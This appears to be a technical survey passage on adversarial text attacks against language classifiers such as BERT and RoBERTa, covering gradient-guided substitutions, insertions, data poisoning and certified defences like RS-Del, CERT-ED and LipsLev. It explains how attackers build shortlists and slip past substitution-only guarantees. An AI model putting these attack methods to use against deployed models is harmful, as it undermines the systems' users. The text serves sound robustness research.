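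### Predicted and exact changes in recent models

Most recent measurements of the gradient's accuracy come from activation patching, and their results vary widely. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared gradient estimates with the exact effects in two models that control robots. In GR00T N1.7 the correlation was 0.946, so the gradient was a good substitute for the exact measurement. In π0.5 it was 0.089, not significantly different from zero, so the method's accuracy in one model does not show that it will be accurate in another.

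Zhao and colleagues report a good match for a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They scaled down one token's internal vector at one layer, by different amounts up to complete removal, and measured the fall in the probability of the correct answer. The median fall was within about 10% of the gradient's prediction. However, they used only eight worked solutions to school mathematics problems, and individual cases can be much further off than the median. They also compared only the quarter of cases with the largest real effects, which excluded any tokens with a large predicted effect but a small real one.

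Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the estimate and the exact measurement select the same tokens. The two selections agreed on 72% of the most important 30% of tokens, compared with 30% expected by chance. For the top half, they agreed on 81%, compared with 50% by chance. The estimate is good enough to decide roughly which tokens to keep, but more than a quarter of its choices at the 30% cutoff were wrong. Ebrahimi and colleagues found similar partial agreement for character substitutions in translation models.

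The errors may also be systematic, in which case a few exact measurements can correct many estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components of GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the total error, and that within one prompt most errors had the same sign. Their method, Guided-AP, measures a small sample of components exactly and adds the median error to the estimates for the rest. It uses the remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimated effects. On Gemma 2 9B, this lowered the error by 17% to 26% compared with using every exact measurement on the components with the largest estimates. For a component's average effect over many prompts, corrections learned from earlier prompts lowered the error by 75% to 79%.

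Adding the same number to every estimate doesn't change their order, so this shift would make substitution estimates more accurate without improving an attacker's shortlist. A second finding, which matters more for shortlists, is that a large estimated effect doesn't imply a large error. Testing the highest-scoring candidates is therefore a poor way to find those the gradient has badly underrated. An attacker could reserve some exact runs for words chosen without the gradient, as ADAPT does with the model's predictions.

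### Shortlisting, measuring and proving

How much these results matter depends on how the gradient is used. In the most common procedure, the gradient only produces a shortlist of substitutions, which are then tested by running the model. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020), on planting harmful examples in training data, tests 50 tokens per position because the approximation "may be loose". For a 20-word sentence, that takes 1,000 runs, compared with 799,980 to test every possible substitution.

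A shortlist can be useful even if the gradient is very noisy. Suppose that 0.5% of all words would raise the loss, and that 2% of the words on the shortlist would. Although 98% of the shortlisted words would then fail, an attacker who tests 64 of them has a 73% chance of finding at least one that works, compared with 27% for 64 random words. Running the model on each candidate gives its exact loss, so the attacker can reject words that the gradient wrongly favored, and keep the current text if none of the candidates works.

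Exact runs on the shortlist can't recover words that the gradient underrated and left out, and a comparison with random edits doesn't identify them either. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) pairs every substitution from a 50-token shortlist with a random one at the same position. This is a fair way to measure how much the gradient adds, but it doesn't measure how much more damage the best word outside the shortlist would have done.

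Using the estimate itself as the measurement is riskier, since nothing corrects a wrong value. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* does this when it divides the grade for a reasoning step among the step's tokens. The paper concedes that the scores can be noisy, and limits the damage by giving every token the full grade first and using the scores only to add a share on top:

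token's reward = step's grade × (1 + η × token's share of the total influence)

Raising η from 0.5 to 1 lowered the trained model's score by 0.6 points, which the paper attributes to the extra noise. The model still did better than one trained with the same reward for every token. So the estimates were informative enough to improve training on average, but that isn't evidence that the score for any particular token was right.

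The gradient is least suited to showing that no harmful substitution exists. A small gradient means only that the loss is flat close to the current text. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes the same problem for attribution patching. In the toy model, replacing 0 with 2 raises the loss by about seven times the gradient's estimate. Averaging the gradient along the path to the new value reduces the problem, but it requires separate runs for each new word because each has a different path.

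A proof from the gradient would need the limit given by Zhao and colleagues, including β, the largest curvature on the line to every word in the vocabulary. The gradient at one point doesn't determine β, and Zhao and colleagues don't give its value. The alternative is to test every candidate. Testing all single substitutions in a 20-word sentence takes 799,980 runs, which is feasible with a small model and would settle the question for that sentence. Testing all pairs of substitutions would take about 300 billion runs.

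## Why attacks keep to substitutions, and what such tests miss

Most attacks that use gradients only replace words or tokens, so they don't test what happens when words are added or removed. Even testing every possible substitution in a 20-word sentence would leave sentences of 19 or 21 words untested. Zhang and colleagues left insertion and deletion out of their gradient-guided Metropolis-Hastings attack, giving the undefined derivative as their reason. But attackers also prefer substitutions for speed and to reduce the risk of spoiling the text, and both reasons would matter even if the derivative existed.

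### Gradient, speed or validity

Abad Rocamora and colleagues, who built Charmer, support the gradient explanation. They write that token attacks became prominent because they can use gradients, while character attacks received less attention because they can't easily use them. They add that many people thought character attacks were easy to defend against.

Many attacks that don't use a gradient also keep to substitutions, so the lack of an exact gradient can't be the only reason. *WADBERT* (2026) tests its detector for malicious web requests with four black-box attacks. Three of them (TextFooler, BERT-Attack and BAE-R) only replace words, while the fourth, CLARE, can also insert or merge them.

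Speed matters most in adversarial training, in which a program attacks a model throughout its training and adds the altered texts to the training data. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained the HotFlip classifier this way on character substitutions alone, because insertions and deletions took far longer to generate. To save more time, the program made all the best-scoring substitutions at once after a single backward pass, instead of searching step by step, and changed a fifth of the characters. After this training, the attack's success rate fell from 98.16% to 69.32%, and the error on unaltered news texts fell from 8.27% to 7.65%. They tested the trained model only against substitutions, so these figures don't show whether it also resisted insertions and deletions.

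Keeping a running total of the shift terms would have avoided most of the delay, and speed matters less to an attacker with a single text. Charmer's exact search takes only about a second on a short review.

In *AdvExpander*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2020) give a reason unrelated to computation: insertions and deletions produce more varied texts but are much less popular because they are more likely to make an example invalid. If an edit changes the right answer, the model isn't wrong to change its output. An attacker can at least compare a substituted word with the original, which isn't possible for an inserted word. The word-level version of HotFlip required the embeddings of the old and new words to have a cosine similarity above 0.8 and the words to be the same part of speech.

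This explains the habits of word-level attackers better than those of character-level ones, because a stray bracket or full stop rarely changes what a sentence means. Substitutions don't reliably preserve meaning either. *TextGrad*, a paper on a gradient-based token attack, found that 56.5% of its attacks changed the meaning of the sentence, according to Abad Rocamora and colleagues. Some attackers also treat insertion and deletion differently. *T2VAttack* (2025), which attacks models that generate video from text, uses substitution and insertion but leaves out deletion because it changes the prompt more noticeably.

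Shao and colleagues found a way to make insertions valid, but it takes much more work than applying a similarity threshold. Their program uses grammar rules to find phrases that can take a modifier, and a generator trained on ordinary text proposes the modifiers. The program keeps those that most lower the model's confidence in the right answer. When the task is to detect paraphrases and the two questions do mean the same thing, it adds the same modifier to both. In one example it changed "most people" to "most people whom I interviewed" in both questions, and BERT no longer recognized them as paraphrases.

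All three explanations seem right for some attacks. The missing gradient matters most to white-box attackers of transformers, and validity matters most to anyone who edits whole words. Current attacks often use the gradient only for substitutions. For example, *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) uses HotFlip's gradient to replace tokens, but makes insertions and deletions with simple string edits that don't use the model's parameters.

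### Inserting a letter by replacing a token

The restriction has exceptions, including HotFlip's shift estimate and the trained blank in VL-Attack. CWBA, the character attack by Liu and colleagues, avoids the restriction by substituting pieces of words that can differ in length. If the attack splits "boston" into "bo", "st" and "on", replacing "st" with "sit" inserts a letter, and replacing it with "s" deletes one. The word still has three tokens in each case, so the gradient exists throughout, provided the model's tokenizer later splits the new word in the same way.

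However, splitting the word into three pieces already changes the number of tokens, so the gradient applies to the split text, much as a gradient at a placeholder applies to the intermediate sentence. This does little harm here, because CWBA only has to check whether the finished text makes the model err, not how far the loss has moved from its original value.

CWBA can insert and delete letters, but one of its penalties discourages this by keeping each piece close to its original length. Typical results are "econ0my" for "economy" and "robk" for "rock". When Liu and colleagues removed the penalty, the average edit distance on news texts rose from 17.3 to 26.7, while the model's accuracy under attack fell only from 3.2% to 3.0%. Accuracy was already so low that this comparison can't show how much the extra freedom helps the attack. The attack is also limited to spellings for which the vocabulary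 has suitable pieces.

### What training on token substitutions leaves open

The restriction is most harmful when people treat resistance to substitutions as resistance to small edits in general. Two of the models that Shao and colleagues attacked came with a proof that, on many texts, replacing words with allowed alternatives could not change their answers. Inserting modifiers cut the accuracy of both to well below chance. The proof was correct but covered only texts with the original number of words.

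Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested whether training against one kind of attack protects against another. They trained BERT on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, from five random starting points. One group of models trained on texts from TextGrad and the other on texts from Charmer, which could make one character edit per text. They then attacked the models with TextFooler, which replaces words, and with Charmer under the same limit. The attack columns show the share of correctly classified texts that each attack caused the model to misclassify.

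| Training | Accuracy on unaltered texts | Character attack succeeds | Token attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.43% | 64.02% | 95.16% |
| Against TextGrad | 80.94 ± 0.60% | 67.34 ± 4.87% | 71.36 ± 3.63% |
| Against Charmer | 87.20 ± 1.34% | 20.34 ± 1.17% | 95.17 ± 1.15% |

Training against TextGrad made the token attack succeed less often but gave no protection against single-character edits. Training against Charmer had the opposite result. Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that TextGrad training weakens a model against character edits, but the rise in the attack success rate, from 64.02% to 67.34%, is smaller than the spread between runs. The ordinary model's figures have no spread, and its accuracy and token-attack figure match those of the public BERT model from their main experiments, so it is probably a single model.

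The success rates also don't reflect that the TextGrad-trained models get fewer texts right before any attack. Across all texts, the average figures imply that about 33% are still classified correctly under the character attack after ordinary training, 26% after TextGrad training and 69% after Charmer training. By this measure TextGrad training does look harmful, mostly because it lowered accuracy on unattacked texts by more than 11 points.

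The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of changing a text's length, because TextGrad and Charmer also edit units of different sizes, and Charmer can substitute characters too. A separate result suggests that the size of the unit matters a great deal. Liu and colleagues took a model that labels the words in travel queries and trained it on texts from CWBA, whose penalties favour same-length changes. The model's score rose from 9.3 to 58.5 out of 100 under CWBA, and from 27.4 to 44.8 under DeepWordBug, a black-box attack whose typing errors include added and missing letters. Training on one kind of misspelling therefore also helped against others, though less. A cleaner test, which neither group ran, would train on character substitutions alone and attack with character insertions alone.

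### A vote over shortened copies

The older proofs covered only substitutions for much the same reason as the attacks. Many relied on interval bound propagation, which sets a lower and an upper limit for each input number and calculates how far the output can move within those limits. This requires a fixed number of inputs. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) gives a proof that covers substitutions, insertions and deletions, and it needs only the model's answers, not a gradient with respect to the text.

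Their method changes the classifier. It makes many copies of the input, deletes each token from each copy independently with probability p, classifies the copies and returns the most common answer. Two texts that differ by a few edits share a long subsequence, which remains when the tokens that differ are deleted. Random deletion sometimes removes all of those tokens, and what remains could then have come from either text. Many of the shortened copies are therefore the same for both texts, so their votes can't differ much.

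To see this in the toy model, we can add a rule that calls a sentence "low" if its weighted average is below 1.2 and "high" otherwise. The sentence (0, 1) is low, and so are all its shortened copies, counting an empty copy as low. Inserting a 2 raises the average to 1.575, so the plain classifier switches to "high". Suppose the classifier instead votes over copies made with a deletion rate of 0.6. Every copy that keeps the 2 is high, but 60% of the copies lose it, so the answer remains "low". With two inserted 2s, only 36% of the copies lose both, and the answer changes to "high".

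Let μ be the share of copies that vote for the winning class. One edit leaves that class with at least the following share:

- a token added: p × μ
- a token removed: (μ − 1 + p) / p
- a token replaced: μ − 1 + p

For a replacement, copies that keep the old token make up a share 1 − p, so at worst the class loses all of their votes. The remaining μ − (1 − p) comes from copies without that token, which the new text produces with the same probability. With p = 0.9 and μ = 0.95, the class is guaranteed a vote share of 0.855 after an addition, 0.944 after a removal and 0.850 after a replacement.

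Replacement always gives the lowest of the three, so a limit that allows for r replacements also allows for r edits of any kind. After r edits the class still has at least μ − 1 + pʳ of the votes. With two classes and a simple majority, the answer can't change as long as this is at least one half, which gives the certified radius:

r = log(1.5 − μ) / log p, rounded down

For p = 0.9 and μ = 0.95, the radius is log 0.55 / log 0.9 = 5.67, so no combination of up to five insertions, deletions and substitutions can change the answer. In this method, a guarantee against substitutions alone would have the same radius, so covering insertions and deletions as well does not reduce it.

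The radius in this example rises to 6 if the attacker can only add tokens, and to 21 if they can only remove them. The figure that applies depends on whether the defender has the original text or the altered one. A spam filter receives the message after the attacker has added words, so the original is a few deletions away and the larger radius applies. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), which derives a guarantee against insertions, calls the two edits dual for this reason.

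A long file has too many possible shortened copies to classify them all, so the program samples some and uses a cautious lower estimate of μ. The guarantee therefore holds only with a chosen probability, such as 95%. It also applies only to the voting classifier, so it doesn't show whether an existing model is safe. To get the guarantee, a tester has to replace that model with a slower one trained on shortened copies.

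Huang and colleagues tested the method on MalConv, a convolutional network that reads a program file byte by byte and decides whether it is malicious. The table gives the results for one of their two sets of files. The last column is the radius that a unanimous vote would give, calculated from the formula.

| Deletion rate | Accuracy | Median radius in bytes | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
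| None | 98.9% | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

The median radius is at or near the maximum in every row, so the votes must be almost unanimous, and a better classifier could hardly raise it. Only deleting more bytes can raise it, and that eventually lowers accuracy. With 99.5% of bytes deleted, the network sees one byte in 200 and is still right almost as often as before. Natural-language text can lose far fewer words before accuracy drops. The radius of 137 bytes is only about 0.06% of a typical file, although Huang and colleagues note that it could cover some real evasions. In a sample of files, 83% of the matches found by a widely used set of malware rules depended on fewer than 128 bytes.

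### Guarantees for text

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, extended the method to any number of classes and applied it to RoBERTa, a transformer. They define a token as anything between spaces, so one edit covers any misspelling of a word, however many letters it changes. Splitting "charming" into "ch rming" counts as two, a replacement and an insertion. With several classes, r edits can take up to 1 − pʳ of the votes from the winner and give the same amount to the runner-up, whose share is μ′. The radius is therefore

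r = log((2 + μ′ − μ) / 2) / log p, rounded down

They compared this with RanMASK, a similar voting method that hides words behind mask tokens instead of deleting them. The masked copies keep the length of the original, so RanMASK's guarantee covers only substitutions and does not hold if even one word is inserted.

| Data | Plain RoBERTa | RanMASK accuracy | RanMASK median radius | CERT-ED accuracy | CERT-ED median radius |
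|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 94.84% | 93.91% | 2 | 93.33% | 2 |
| IMDB film reviews | 93.47% | 86.87% | 2 | 88.26% | 2 |
| Spam | 98.02% | 97.65% | 6 | 97.81% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 99.16% | 97.91% | 6 | 98.28% | 6 |
| Satirical news | 94.22% | 90.10% | 7 | 92.07% | 8 |

CERT-ED was more accurate on every collection except AG's News, whose texts are the shortest, and its radius was never smaller. An equal radius also covers many more texts when it includes insertions and deletions.

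Against real attacks, CERT-ED resisted word substitutions and character changes better than RanMASK on all five collections, but it did worse against attacks that insert words on the two collections that aren't about spam or dubious news. On AG's News, accuracy under CLARE was 67.9% with CERT-ED and 77.3% with RanMASK, compared with 29.5% for plain RoBERTa. Huang and colleagues attribute CERT-ED's lower accuracy to its speed. Every attack had a ten-minute limit, and CERT-ED runs about three times faster, so CLARE could try 8,891 texts on average against it and only 4,253 against RanMASK. That is plausible, but a comparison with equal numbers of attempts would have settled it. Both defences also kept much of their accuracy against attacks that their guarantees didn't cover, so a small radius doesn't mean that a model fails just beyond it.

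The validity problem that discourages attackers from inserting words can also make a guarantee against insertions unwelcome to defenders. Adding "not" to a film review may reverse its meaning, and a classifier that provably ignores any one inserted word must then be wrong about one of the two versions. The RS-Del paper makes the same point about substitutions with "He loves cat" and "He hates cat", which differ by one word. Sentiment often depends on a single word, and CERT-ED lost the most accuracy, 5.2 points, on the reviews.

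CERT-ED uses one deletion rate for all texts, although a long article can lose a larger share of its words than a short message and remain intelligible. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, raise the rate with length:

deletion rate = the larger of a fixed minimum and 1 − k / (number of tokens)

When the rate is above its minimum, each copy keeps about k tokens, whatever the length of the text. For example, if the minimum is 0.9 and k is 23, the rate is 0.9 for a text of 230 words and 0.975 for one of 920 words. The largest possible radius against substitutions is then 6 for the shorter text and 27 for the longer one.

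Insertions and deletions make the proof harder because they change the text's length, and the deletion rate depends on that length. The original and edited texts can still produce the same shortened copy, but the ratio of their probabilities of producing it now depends on how many tokens the copy keeps. The proof therefore assumes the least favourable spread of votes over copies of different lengths. The program checks every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions totalling one edit, then two, and so on until the guarantee fails.

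AdaptDel and a version that tunes the rate for each range of lengths increased the average certified radius by more than 50% on four collections of text, again with RoBERTa. Their accuracy on unaltered texts was at most 2% below that of the fixed-rate methods. The gains came mostly from long texts, so they offer little to someone who classifies short messages.

### A limit on the effect of each edit

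The vote gives a guarantee that holds only with some probability, and it takes thousands of runs per text. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, get a certain guarantee from one run. Their method, LipsLev, limits how much a single character edit can change the classifier's margin, which is the score of the predicted class minus the score of another class. The limit applies to the full jump between two texts, so it doesn't require a continuous path between them.

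We can see the idea by replacing the toy model's weighted average with a plain sum. If the vocabulary runs from −2 to 2, inserting or deleting a word changes the sum by at most 2, and replacing one changes it by at most 4. No edit of any kind can change it by more than 4. Suppose a sentence's sum is 9 and the answer changes only when the sum falls to 0 or below. Then no two edits can change the answer, because 9 − 2 × 4 is still positive. In general, the certified radius is

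margin / largest change per edit, rounded down

LipsLev applies this to a convolutional network that reads characters and adds up its filters' outputs over all positions. It follows an edit through the layers with a version of edit distance for lists of vectors, in which removing a vector counts as its length and replacing one counts as the distance between the old and new vectors. Each layer can stretch this distance by at most a certain factor, and the product of these factors is the limit for the whole network.

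In an ordinarily trained network, the limit on how much a single edit can change the margin is too high to be useful. One such network was 87.2% accurate on SST-2, but its limit was 129, so the method could not verify any text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer's output by its factor during training, which keeps the limit at or below 1. Accuracy then fell to 66.6%.

On AG's News, the most accurate constrained network classified 74.80% of the texts correctly. LipsLev verified that 38.80% of all texts would still be classified correctly after any single character edit, and 13.93% after any two. Testing every single edit by brute force showed that 62.07% were safe, so LipsLev's conservative limit missed more than a third of these texts. But LipsLev took about a hundredth of a second per text, while brute force took 29 seconds and was too slow to use for two edits.

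The same experiment allows a rare comparison between an attack and the true worst case. One edit by Charmer reduced the network's accuracy to 62.20%, and the true worst case was 62.07%. So although Charmer tries only a shortlist of positions, it found a successful single edit for nearly every text that had one, at least on this small network. For two edits, Charmer left 46.47% of the texts correctly classified and LipsLev verified 13.93%, so the true worst-case accuracy could be anywhere between those figures.

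The networks in these tests had a single convolutional layer. Huang and colleagues point out that LipsLev works only for convolutional networks, and that its accuracy and guarantees are much weaker than those of the deletion vote. Transformers are a problem for LipsLev because there is no finite limit on how much their attention layers can stretch the distance between two inputs. Most transformers also use a tokenizer, so LipsLev would need a limit on how much one changed letter can alter the tokens.
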